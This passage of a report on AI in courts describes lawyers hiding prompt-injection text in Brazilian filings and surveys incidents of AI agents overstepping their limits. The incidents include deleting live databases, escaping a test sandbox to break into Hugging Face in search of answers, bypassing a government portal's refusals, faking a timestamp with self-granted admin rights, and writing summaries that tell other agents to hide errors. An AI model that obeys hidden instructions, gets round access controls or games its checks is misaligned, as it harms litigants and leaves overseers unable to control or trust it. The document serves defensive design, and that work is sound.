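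The hidden passage argued for the lawyer's side and suggested the outcome. Much of it was advocacy he could have put in visible type, so a filter that looks only for commands addressed to AI might have missed it. The court's technology staff found the text with a tool they had built to identify malicious interference, according to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). They then alerted the office of Justice Cristiano Zanin.

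The lawyer admitted what he had done and said his client had not known. He said he acted out of distress because the lower courts had not examined his argument. Elliott also claimed that the courts had not considered his case properly, though both men had an obvious reason to offer a sympathetic motive.

Zanin denied that the text could have reached his vote through AI, saying he does not use it in his analyses. On September 25, the day online voting opened, he and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine the lawyer R$3,242, twice the monthly minimum wage. Their votes were not yet a final result. Zanin also referred the matter to the bar and to federal prosecutors.

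Five days later, Moraes fined a different lawyer R$5,000. The lawyer was defending a man accused over the attacks of January 8, 2023, when rioters invaded the buildings of Brazil's Congress, presidency and Supreme Federal Court. The lawyer's petition contained an instruction to deny all GPT commands, hidden in small letters at the top of the document, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026).

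The purpose of that instruction is unclear. It doesn't ask for a decision in the client's favor, and it names a family of OpenAI models, not a tool of the court. It may have been meant to stop any chatbot from working on the petition, whoever was using it. *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reports that the court's technical staff found the text and called it a possible attempt to get around security mechanisms or override the official system's instructions. *Moraes multa advogado por usar comando oculto de IA em petição* (Freitas and Ramalho, 2026) describes the staff's conclusion more firmly, as an attempt to manipulate the court's decision. None of these accounts describes an AI tool obeying the instruction.

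The lawyer told Freitas and Ramalho that he had only filed a document another lawyer had prepared, and that his firm was too large to establish who wrote the text. RedeTV! reported that he had appealed the fine by early November. Moraes had also asked the bar to consider disciplinary action and federal prosecutors to examine whether a crime had been committed.

### Forty filings at the Superior Court of Justice

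On November 11, Bonin (2026) reported in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* that the Superior Court of Justice had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. The court's staff use a generative AI tool, STJ Logos, which the commands could have been meant to influence.

RedeTV! describes a petition filed at the court in a murder case. It contained an instruction for any AI reading it to interpret the text in a way that accepted the defense's arguments. The case went to federal prosecutors and the Paraíba bar. The instruction was aimed at the decision-maker's AI, because a prosecutor's AI would have no reason to accept the defense's arguments on the court's behalf.

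Luis Felipe Salomão, a justice of the court, told Bonin that all the systems that affect the court's daily work have barriers against this kind of fraud. The 40 detections suggest that some of those barriers work, but they do not show how many commands got past them. A count of filings also does not show how many people were responsible, since one lawyer can reuse the same text in many documents.

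RedeTV! reports a wider count by the television program *Fantástico*, which found 83 cases of fraudulent commands identified by the courts, including state courts, the Superior Court of Justice and the Supreme Federal Court. The two figures should not be added together, because the 83 already include cases at the Superior Court of Justice and a case may contain more than one filing.

### Is hiding the text enough?

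In most of these cases, nobody showed that the text had any effect. The judge in Parauapebas held, in passages quoted by Sagin, that the attempt is complete once a document containing the command is filed with the court, whether or not the command works. On this view, it does not matter that the employer never replied or that Galileu may have blocked the text.

Spader reached a similar conclusion under different law, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt". Moraes also focused on the act and its purpose when he described hiding commands to influence judicial decisions or get around AI models as an offense against the dignity of justice.

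A strong practical argument for this approach is that a rule requiring harm would excuse anyone whose hidden text the court found early enough to prevent it. Even when the court finds the text late, it may be unable to prove harm, because it would have to show that the summary would have been different without the hidden sentence and that the difference affected the judge. The approach also avoids the uncertainty over the target in Parauapebas, since a filing designed to sabotage the opponent's defense corrupts the case even if the court uses no AI.

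The approach does not require proof of harm, but it is less convincing when it is unclear who wrote the text, because intent must still be proven. CIJMG (2026), an advisory center of the Minas Gerais courts, treats hidden prompts as inherently deliberate, unlike invented citations, which it attributes to negligence. That view is reasonable for the person who wrote the prompt, but harder to apply to someone who signed a document containing text they could not see, as the lawyer in the January 8 case says happened.

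The Parauapebas judge answered that defense by holding that whoever signs and files a petition is solely responsible for its contents. This rule stops lawyers in a large firm from escaping punishment by blaming one another, but it could also lead to punishment for a junior lawyer who filed a colleague's document in good faith. Before treating the signature as proof of intent, a court could ask for earlier drafts and editing records, which might show who added the text.

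Another objection is that Brazilian law generally exempts lawyers from fines for offenses against the dignity of justice. Article 77 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows these fines, up to 20% of a claim's value, but its sixth paragraph generally exempts lawyers and leaves their discipline to the bar. The Parauapebas judge set the exemption aside, reasoning that it covers lawyers doing their job and that a lawyer who acts as an "agent of sabotage" against the judicial system is no longer doing it.

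Sagin considers this reasoning legally sound, because the exemption is meant to protect lawyers' independence and planting secret commands is not part of representing a client. But the fines apply only to misconduct, so if serious misconduct removes the exemption, it mainly protects lawyers whose misconduct is minor. The hidden sentence was also probably meant to help the client win, which makes it harder to treat as unrelated to representation. The judge could have followed the article's text by sending the case to the bar without a fine. That outcome is not necessarily mild, as the suspensions in Paraíba show.

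Neither Pontes nor Macia reports how the Supreme Federal Court justices dealt with the exemption. The appeal against the R$5,000 fine could give the court a reason to address it.

The difference between the fines also has little to do with how dangerous each text was. The Parauapebas case involved a single sentence in an undefended employment claim, and the judge chose half the legal maximum, partly because the text had caused no concrete harm. Since he calculated the fine as a share of the claim, it still came to about 26 times the amount that Zanin and Moraes voted for in September. Their case involved more than 400 words of hidden argument before the country's highest court.

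Criminal liability is less settled. Sagin writes that some scholars would apply the crime of procedural fraud, which carries three months to two years of detention. The offense covers artificially altering the state of a place, thing or person to mislead a judge or an expert. Text hidden in a filing misleads software first, so a prosecutor would probably have to argue that the filer intended to mislead the judge through the software.

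### What detected attempts can show

People with something to gain have hidden text for AI in court filings, from local labor courts to the Supreme Federal Court. A judge in Connecticut detected it by noticing a gap on a printed page, and software found it in Brasília.

The known cases do not show how common the practice is. Brazil's known total grew from one publicized punishment in May to 83 cases by November, but courts were also looking harder. In June, Brazil's National Council of Justice had proposed measures to detect hidden commands. Publicity may also have taught some lawyers the method and deterred others from using it. The available counts cannot separate these causes.

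Bonin's headline figure gives the number of hidden commands found but not the number of filings searched, so it cannot show what share of filings were affected. If the Superior Court of Justice found 40 hidden commands, the share would be 4% if it searched 1,000 filings but 0.004% if it searched a million.

The known cases also overrepresent methods that are easy to find, such as white text. Lerer points to methods that are harder to detect, such as putting instructions in a file's metadata or in characters that take up no space. He writes that Argentine courts have no procedures for detecting them and that nobody knows whether litigants there use them. Tavares warns in a headline that the known cases are only the tip of the iceberg. This is plausible because some methods are hard to detect, but a list of detected cases can't confirm it.

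Successful attacks are especially likely to go unreported. A judge who receives a misleading but fluent summary, as in the eviction example, sees nothing to report. The lack of a proven success is weak evidence of how often these attacks work. Successes may still be rare, because some of the known commands were so vague or badly aimed that a model might not have done anything useful with them.

The concentration of cases in Brazil is also hard to interpret. Brazilian courts use AI widely and lawyers know it, so there may be more attempts there. But some of those courts also have software that looks for hidden text, so they may detect more of them. A country with no reported cases may have no attackers, or its courts may never have checked. Elliott's text was discovered because one judge happened to be reading on paper, in a court that did not use AI to review filings.

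Old filings could provide better evidence. Sagin argues that an audit of Codex, the national store of case documents, would easily find hidden text because the documents are already in plain text. That would work for an obvious command such as the one in Parauapebas, but less well for the 400 words of argument at the Supreme Federal Court, which would look like ordinary advocacy in plain text. Auditors would do better to take a random sample of the original PDFs and compare the stored text with an image of each page. They could then estimate how often filings contain text hidden in those ways, including filings no one had suspected.

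## How does an agent come to act without authorization?

An agent acts without authorization when it does something without approval from anyone entitled to give it. The agent may well have the technical access it needs. For example, a clerk's office can give an agent a login that can close cases without anyone deciding that the agent should close a particular one. An attacker may be behind the act, but agents have also exceeded their authority without being attacked.

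None of the incidents described here happened in a court or involved a court record, and many occurred in tests by AI companies. The court examples are hypothetical.

### A wrong call to a powerful function

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to mark a motion as resolved. The model misreads the list of available functions and requests the one that closes the whole case. The request is valid, so the software runs it, and the case drops off the judge's list of pending matters.

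In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on a Claude model, deleted the software company PocketOS's live database and backups, according to Hu and Qin (2026) in *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？*. PocketOS later recovered the data, but its customers' businesses had already suffered.

An agent may also use a powerful function because it lacks a narrower one. *Pandora's Bots*, a briefing by the law firm Akerman, summarizes *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study in which researchers gave six agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run software. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. One of them asked an agent to delete one email. The agent had no function for that, so it wiped its owner's entire email system and reported that the confidential information was gone, although it was still available on the email provider's website.

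A court can reduce this risk by giving the agent narrow functions, such as one that changes the status of a single motion and cannot affect the rest of the case.

### A hijacked instruction

If the agent reading the landlord's eviction petition could change the court's calendar, the hidden sentence might say that the tenant has agreed to leave and that the hearing should be canceled. The agent would cancel it under the court's login.

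Hidden instructions can also reach an agent through its own rules. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a shared rules document and later hid instructions in it. The agent followed the instructions because it treated the document as part of its operating rules. It tried to shut down other agents, removed users from the shared workspace and sent unauthorized emails.

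Many clerks' offices have a manual of local procedures that they might give to an agent. If any employee could edit the agent's copy, an attacker with one stolen password could change how the agent handled every case. The office should therefore control edits to that copy as strictly as changes to its software.

### A task delegated too broadly

A presiding judge tells an agent to dismiss every case that has been inactive for a year. The agent finds a lawsuit with no filings for fourteen months and dismisses it. But the lawsuit was inactive because the defendant had filed for bankruptcy, which in the United States automatically pauses most suits against a debtor. The agent followed the judge's instruction, but the judge had forgotten to make an exception for cases paused by bankruptcy.

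Akerman describes a case from late February 2026 in which a developer used a coding agent to move a website and forgot to upload a configuration file. The agent began with a limited cleanup, then destroyed the site's entire infrastructure, reasoning that this would be "cleaner and simpler". It wiped 2.5 years of student work from an education platform and the automated backups. The developer recovered nearly two million rows of data after paying for better technical support and waiting 24 hours.

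Akerman distinguishes agents that amplify a human mistake from agents that ignore explicit instructions. The incident does not fit neatly into either group, because the developer made the first mistake but the agent expanded the cleanup on its own. A narrower task would have limited the damage. The judge in the court example could have asked for a list of inactive cases and why each had stopped, then dismissed cases personally.

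### A faulty or malicious component

Developers extend agents with add-ons, often called skills or plugins, which contain code, instructions or both. Suppose a court installs an add-on that calculates deadlines, and an update accidentally removes a court holiday from its calendar. Deadlines that should move to the day after the holiday now fall on the holiday itself. The agent then marks some on-time filings as late, although the model has made no mistake and nobody has attacked the court.

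A malicious date calculator could return correct dates while copying sealed filings to an outside server. Qu and colleagues describe a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious skills on ClawHub, an open marketplace for agent add-ons, to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They also cite an audit of 42,447 skills that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and its presence doesn't show that a skill is malicious. The risk would also be different for a court buying from an established vendor than for someone browsing an open marketplace.

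Agents can also produce malicious components themselves. Martin (2026) reports in *The AI Law Professor* that, during a security test that went wrong, a model published fake software under a name that a setup document already used. Fifteen machines installed the software, which collected their passwords.

### A boundary crossed to finish the task

Suppose an agent has to serve papers on every party by Friday, but one address is in a sealed record and the database denies the agent access. The agent finds an employee's password in an old file and uses it to get the address. Nobody told it to use the password, but it needed the address to finish the task.

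An OpenAI agent did something comparable in June 2026 on an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. After the portal repeatedly refused its requests for data, the agent found a workaround and reached non-public files, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). By late September, the government and OpenAI had found no sign that it had reached patients' records, but investigators were still examining a report that it had also written files to an internal server. The harm was limited partly because the portal held aggregate figures, whereas a court database might hold the names of informants.

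The largest known incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had used a previously unknown flaw to get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the tests.

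OpenAI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Up to 700 agents were involved, according to the Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026). California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

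Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they believed the grading software would also check how they had found it. The software did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

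A smaller example from OpenAI's training is closer to court work. OpenAI asked an agent to save a post on a test website so that it showed a particular time, but the site had no function for setting the time. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent gave itself administrator rights and altered a running program to change the time. The training process rewarded it for this. If a court told an agent that the docket must show service by March 3, and service had failed, the agent would similarly have to choose whether to report the failure or falsify the date.

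### Errors of setup and choices of the model

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four came from tests built by the same outside partner. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

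Martin compares the models to a new associate at a law firm who hears that every file is a training exercise and then treats a live client file as one too. He applies the comparison to both companies' cases. It works for Anthropic's four but fits OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI's agents had to break out of the sandbox to reach the internet. One agent's output described its actions as an attack on a third party that was "arguably unauthorized".

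Courts could easily make the same kind of setup mistake. Suppose a court tests an agent on a copy of its docket and forgets to disconnect the copy from the email system. The agent would send notices to real litigants, even if it followed its test instructions. Replacing every address in the copy with a dummy one would prevent this without relying on the agent.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute provides better evidence about the model's choices, because the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub,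 a site where programmers share software. Internet access made these actions possible but not inevitable, since the model stayed within scope in the other 34 runs. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests.

The software and instructions around a model can also affect its choices. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. This suggests that the July tests were far more dangerous than ordinary use of ChatGPT. The result is less relevant to a court that builds its own agent directly on a model, because that agent would not have ChatGPT's safeguards.

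Newer models also behave better in at least one test. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and measured how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The sandbox was weak for all of them, so most of the difference probably comes from the models.

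The low rates may partly reflect models recognizing the test. In a separate set of audits, reviewers judged that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The 3.1% figure could therefore underestimate the rate in real work.

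It could also be far too high, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to give the model an opportunity to misbehave. In its assessment of the earlier Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and these were aimed at finishing the user's task. Fulton County's software handles nearly 12,000 documents a month without staff, so even one unwanted action per 10,000 documents would mean about one a month.

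### From a misread date to a served notice

Errors can spread when several agents divide a job. Suppose four agents handle a debt case, and the court gives the defendant an extension until March 31 to answer the claim.

The order is a faint scan. An agent that reads incoming documents misses the last digit of the deadline and enters March 3 in the deadline field. The field has no room for a note that the scan was hard to read, so the entry doesn't show that the date is uncertain.

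On March 4, a second agent compares deadlines with filings and finds that the defendant has not answered. The creditor, which has thousands of cases and relies on the docket, requests a default, the formal finding that a defendant failed to respond in time. A third agent checks the request against the docket, finds that the dates match and enters the default. A fourth serves notice of the default on both sides and reports the task complete.

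The defendant received a notice of default four weeks before the answer was due, although only one of the four agents made a mistake. The other three did their jobs correctly with a wrong date, so making them more accurate would not have helped. A fifth agent assigned to check the work would also have approved it if it had read the deadline field instead of the scanned order.

More agents also mean more chances for a first mistake. If each of four agents independently made an error in 2% of cases, about 8% of cases would contain at least one error.

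Agents can pass on instructions as well as facts. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent paused because it recognized that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how an agent can be manipulated when it does not question goals from other agents. According to Hu and Qin, OpenAI disclosed in September that a malicious instruction can make an agent copy it into later emails and files, where other agents may read it. OpenAI also disclosed that when some models wrote summaries for continuing a task, they included instructions to invent missing data or hide errors.

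OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust instructions from other agents that arrive outside approved channels, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*. That training could help with a message like "GO", but it would not help with the misread deadline, because every agent received that through the court's own database.

A better protection against the wrong date is to store the deadline with a link to the order that set it. Before anyone enters a default, the software would retrieve the scanned order and a person would read the date on it, which would probably reveal the error.

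### Sorting court operations by their effect

A person cannot check every step an agent takes, so a court has to decide which actions most need human approval. Akerman recommends approval for any action that is irreversible, involves confidential information or affects third parties, which in a court would cover almost everything. Li Zhongrui, a security researcher whom Hu and Qin interviewed, recommends human confirmation for high-risk actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting data or transferring money, and limits set in advance for everything else.

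A court could adapt this advice by asking whether each operation changes anyone's legal position and whether the court can fully undo it.

| Operation | Legal effect | Can the court undo it? | Agent's role | Who commits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | None | Yes, unless information leaks | Reads the files for the current task | No approval for each reading |
| Drafting | None until someone adopts the draft | Yes, by discarding it | Writes drafts outside the official record | The judge or clerk who adopts the draft |
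| Scheduling | Little until the parties receive notice | Easily before notice, only partly afterward | Proposes a date and holds the slot | A clerk |
| Serving | Can start a deadline | Only by correction, after people may have acted | Prepares the document and recipient list | A clerk |
| Entering an order | Changes rights or duties | Only by a further order, and the harm may remain | Prepares the text and the docket entry | A judge, or a clerk where the law allows |

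Reading poses the least risk to the record but not to privacy, because a court cannot make someone forget a sealed document they have read. Drafting is also safe for the record, though a slanted draft can influence the judge.

In the table, a clerk completes the final step of service, whereas Shenzhen's guidelines for judicial agents include service among the tasks that agents can do in bulk. A clerk should at least approve the recipients and the deadline, because a notice sent to the wrong address can deprive someone of the chance to respond. Bulk handling is still useful because a busy court sends a great many notices, most of them routine, so the clerk could approve identical routine notices in batches.

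In the default example, entering a deadline effectively decided whether the defendant was in default, because other agents acted on the entry automatically. A court should therefore classify an operation by everything that follows from it without further approval, even if its name suggests clerical work. Entering a deadline would be much less dangerous if a person had to approve any default that resulted.

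Some operations should not be available to an agent at all. An agent that processes filings does not need to delete the case database, so the court should not give it a function that can.

### Letting agents prepare but not commit

Under this arrangement, an agent writes its proposed entry to a queue outside the official record. A clerk sees the proposal next to the supporting passage in the filing and approves it with the clerk's own login. The case-management system then commits exactly the version the clerk approved. If the agent could still edit the entry after approval, the clerk would be responsible for text that nobody had read.

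An instruction to wait for approval may not stop an agent from committing the entry, so its login must be unable to commit it. In February 2026, a director of alignment at an AI company told an agent to suggest changes to her email and wait for approval. Akerman writes that it began deleting messages in bulk, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. In July 2025, another agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, after its user had told it 11 times not to modify anything. Martin advises law firms to rely on limits that a tool cannot avoid rather than on instructions that it can reason its way around.

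Fulton County's software processes most of the county's documents without staff, and requiring a clerk to approve each one would create more work and remove much of the benefit. A county could use fixed rules to commit routine entries with little legal effect and require approval only for those that close a case, start a deadline or change someone's rights. Clerks who approve hundreds of entries a day may also stop reading them, so requiring fewer approvals could be safer and save staff time.

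A technical barrier can also fail, as OpenAI's sandbox did. OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls, on the assumption that any one of them could fail. In a court, one control could be the approval queue. Another could be the case-management system, which would refuse any order that lacks a judge's own authentication. A third could be a circuit breaker, which automatically stops an agent that behaves abnormally.

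An agent also needs an acceptable way to stop when it cannot finish a task. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some turned to riskier methods the longer they worked. A court agent should be able to end a task by reporting that it could not serve a party and referring the case to a clerk. The court should count this as a proper result when measuring the agent's performance. If it counts only completed service, developers may tune the agent to avoid reporting failures.

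### Loading only approved components

A court can keep an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted add-ons, and refuse to load anything else. This would stop an agent from installing a component it found online or wrote itself.

The list should name exact versions, because an update can make a safe component unsafe. When reviewers approve a version, software computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of its files. The system computes the hash again before loading the component and does not run it if the hashes differ. In the example of the missing holiday, this would block the new version of the calculator until someone had reviewed it. The reviewer might still overlook the error, so the court should also test the update on old cases with known deadlines.

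A matching hash proves only that the files have not changed since the review. The reviewers may have missed something, and the hash does not cover instructions that a component downloads while running. Qu and colleagues therefore argue that a system must also confine each component to what it is supposed to do. They find that most defenses for general-purpose agents omit this confinement because their designers assume the tools are trustworthy. The deadline calculator would be simple to confine. It needs only a starting date, the applicable rule and a calendar, so the court can run it with no network connection and no access to case files.

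## Why do court permissions fail when an agent uses them?

When a judge, clerk or lawyer logs in, the court's software checks which records that person may open. An agent often logs in under its own account, with enough access to serve everyone who uses it. The software then checks the agent's permissions, which may be much broader than those of the person making the request.

### Role, case and sealing order

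A person's role sets broad limits on what they can do in a court system. In the US federal courts' filing system, lawyers submit documents, judges and staff manage cases, and the public reads records through a separate portal, PACER, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)*. Roles can also determine which screens an employee sees. A 2023 Tyler Technologies feature sheet lists role-based and page-level security for its jury software.

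Within a role, access usually depends on the case. A family court clerk may need custody files but have no reason to open a murder case. A sealing order can also close a single document, such as a psychologist's report on a child, in a case the clerk handles every day. A person can open a record only if their role, the case and any sealing order all allow it.

Access limits can also change when a judge seals a report or a clerk moves to another division. After a breach of the federal filing system, some district courts stopped relying on software for their most sensitive records and required sealed documents on paper, according to Court Watch's *Chief Justice Stonewalls Congress on PACER Hack, Senator Says*.

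### One login for everyone

A service account is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. Developers like them because the agent needs only one connection to the case-management system. But if the agent serves both the family and criminal divisions, its account needs the access rights of both.

Court permissions can fail when an agent uses them because of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate access uses it for someone who lacks that access. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from phones. An app without permission to read the phone's location gets the location through the settings app, which has permission.

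In a court, the problem could arise like this:

1. A civil clerk asks the agent for everything the court holds on a witness. The witness is also an informant in a sealed criminal case.
2. The agent searches under its service account.
3. The database checks whether the service account may open the sealed file. It may, because the agent also works for the criminal division.
4. The database returns the file, and the model includes the informant's role in its answer.
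5. The clerk reads something that the database would have refused to show under the clerk's own login.

The clerk may have meant no harm. A litigant could cause the same failure on purpose, with a hidden sentence telling the AI to include related criminal files in its summary.

One agent can also become the confused deputy of another. Ji and colleagues set up a household system with a web search agent and an agent that controlled the door locks. The search agent had no access to the locks, but it carried a malicious instruction to ask the lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent unlocked it. In a court, an agent that reads new petitions might ask a records agent for a sealed file that it cannot open itself.

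### A clerk with 120 cases

The damage depends heavily on when the software checks permissions. In a hypothetical court, a clerk is allowed to open 120 of the 50,000 cases in the search index. The clerk asks for motions to postpone a hearing because of illness. The index contains 2,500 such motions, 6 of them in the clerk's cases, and the software normally gives the model the 20 closest matches.

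| When permissions apply | Motions that reach the model | What the clerk sees | What protects other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 6, all from the clerk's cases | All 6 | Their text stays out of the search |
| After the search | Usually none | Usually nothing | Code removes their text before the model receives it |
| Only in an instruction to the model | 20, usually all from other cases | Usually nothing if the model complies, up to 20 motions if it does not | The model's compliance |

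If the software checks permissions first, it searches only the clerk's 120 cases. A hidden instruction in one of the 6 motions could still distort the answer, but it could not make the model reveal the other 2,494, because their text is not in the model's context.

Checking permissions after the search also keeps those motions from the model, but it makes the search almost useless. If the clerk's motions match the question about as well as everyone else's, about 95% of such searches would have none of them in the top 20 results. The software would discard all 20 and report that it had found nothing. It could check further down the list, but only about one match in 417 belongs to the clerk. A message such as "20 results hidden" would reveal that other cases contain similar motions.

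The weakest check is an instruction to use only the clerk's cases, because the model still receives 20 motions about other people's illnesses. It may comply nearly every time, but a mistake by the model or an instruction hidden in any of the motions could expose them.

Permission-aware retrieval, which searches only the records a user is allowed to see, works only if the permissions are current. If the index copies permissions once a night, a report that a judge seals at 10 a.m. stays searchable for the rest of the day. The software can catch this by checking each document it finds against the case-management system before passing it to the model. The software also has to know which clerk is asking. If the request carries only the service account's name, the software will use that account's permissions and search every case in the system.

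### Court systems that failed without AI

Some court software has failed to enforce permissions even without an agent. In February 2022, a complaining witness told the State Bar of California, which disciplines the state's lawyers, that confidential discipline records were appearing on judyrecords, a website that collects court records nationwide. About 322,525 confidential records had been available there since October 2021, according to the State Bar's *Data Breach Updates* (2022). They showed names, case numbers and case types, but not full files, and included complaints that had not led to charges. There was evidence that people had viewed 1,034 of them.

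The State Bar at first suspected unlawful access, but soon concluded that nobody had hacked it. Judyrecords had been gathering public records automatically, and a flaw in the State Bar's portal let it collect confidential ones too. The owner of Judyrecords said the records had been available at a public web address. The State Bar replied that it had never intended the public to use that address for searches.

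Tyler Technologies, which supplies the portal, explains in *Previous Updates* (2022) that courts use it to publish public records and to give approved people access to nonpublic ones. Ninety clients had a public version. Tyler had repaired every portal that might have had the flaw by April 21, 2022.

In 2023, the researcher Jason Parker found similar weaknesses in several court platforms. Someone without a login could reach sensitive documents by changing identifiers and file names in web addresses, according to *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting Web-Based Court Case and Document Management Systems* (2023), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It covers products from Tyler and another supplier, Catalis, and software that some Florida counties built themselves. Users of the Florida systems may have been able to open restricted filings by changing a document's security level or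 altering a page's source code, according to GovTech's *Court Record Systems in Five Counties Potentially Expose Sensitive Legal Filings*.

In 2025, a flaw in juror websites made by Tyler Technologies exposed potential jurors' personal data. *Bug in jury systems used by several US states* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025, TechCrunch) reports that a researcher identified at least a dozen of these sites that appeared to be vulnerable. Juror numbers ran in sequence and the login page did not limit attempts, so a stranger could keep guessing until a number worked. TechNadu's *Tyler Technologies Jury System Flaw Exposes Sensitive Personal Data in US States* lists home addresses, dates of birth and answers to sensitive questionnaires among the exposed data.

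An outsider could exploit these flaws with a simple script, so an agent would add little to that attack. An agent adds more risk when it works inside the court, because it may be logged in all day. SecurityWeek describes flaws in a Catalis filing platform that exposed confidential medical documents, but only to users who had logged in.

An agent also writes the identifiers in its own tool calls. If a search function accepts a case number and a security level and the database doesn't verify either, an attacker could use a hidden sentence to make the model write different values. This would recreate the Florida flaw without anyone editing a web page. An agent may also find such a flaw without an attacker's help, as the OpenAI agent did when it worked around refusals on the Australian Medicare portal.

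### Rights that last too long or spread too far

People often give an agent access for one task and forget to revoke it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. They warn that every "always allow" click or session-wide permission widens an agent's access, with no systematic way to narrow it again. A clerk who clicks "always allow" so that an agent can open a sealed adoption file for one hearing may leave that file open to the agent months later. If the approval is stored with the agent, moving the clerk to another division would not end the agent's access.

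Access rights can also spread when an agent hands part of its job to a sub-agent. Suppose an agent asks a sub-agent to check one mailing address and shares its own login. The sub-agent can then open every record the agent can. It should receive only the access needed to check that address, and never more than the agent has.

The sub-agent may also be unable to tell who gave the order. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that when the coding agent Claude Code starts a sub-agent, the parent's instructions appear where a user's message normally would. The sub-agent could therefore treat its parent's mistaken paraphrase as the clerk's own words. Meng and Liu call for authenticated channels between agents and integrity checks on sub-agents. Those measures can confirm which agent sent a message, but not whether the clerk authorized the request.

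### Tying access to a person, a case and a task

The most direct fix is to give the agent the same access as the person it works for. The blog post *AI Agents Security* recommends treating an agent as an untrusted outsider with the same rights as its user, even if the organization built the agent. A user who gets the agent to request someone else's records would then get the same refusal as if they had asked directly.

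Shenzhen's guidelines go further. Meng and Liu say an agent's rights should be tied to the user's identity and granted according to the case and the user's job. They also call for a separate sandbox for each task and memory that the system isolates by case and clears by task. The guidelines include no test results, so they show what the project group wants but not how well the Shenzhen system does it.

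A court could implement these rules with a temporary credential. When a clerk starts a task, the login system would issue a credential naming the clerk, the agent, the case, the permitted functions and an expiry time. The agent's software would attach it to every tool call. The case-management system would check that the credential covers the request and that the clerk still has the right to make it. In the 120-case example, using the clerk's identity reduces the number of cases the agent can access from 50,000 to 120, and naming the case reduces it to one.

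This makes some work harder. A clerk looking for similar motions needs a credential that covers more than one case. Software that processes filings overnight may run when no clerk is logged in, so it needs its own account. The court can limit that account to new filings and a few functions.

Running an agent with its user's permissions also gives less protection when those permissions are broad. A reader commenting on the blog post gave the example of an agent working for a bank representative, who has much wider access than a customer. A senior court clerk has similarly broad access, so if a planted instruction hijacks the clerk's agent, the agent can misuse everything the clerk's credential covers.

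### Rules enforced outside the model

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access that the current task needs. Many agent products try to enforce this with written instructions, but Wang and colleagues point out that those instructions depend on the same model that an attacker may have compromised. Ordinary code between the model and the database can refuse a tool call regardless of what the model has read.

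*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works this way. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values. If a clerk wants to notify the parties in one case, a rule might permit the notice tool only for that case number and those recipients. Code checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any that match none.

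The agent may learn something during a task that requires different access, so the language model can propose new rules as it works. A solver, a program that tests logical conditions, checks whether the new rules would permit anything the old ones did not. Rules that only narrow the agent's access take effect automatically, but rules that expand it need approval. A hidden instruction might still cause the model to propose wider access, but the model cannot grant it.

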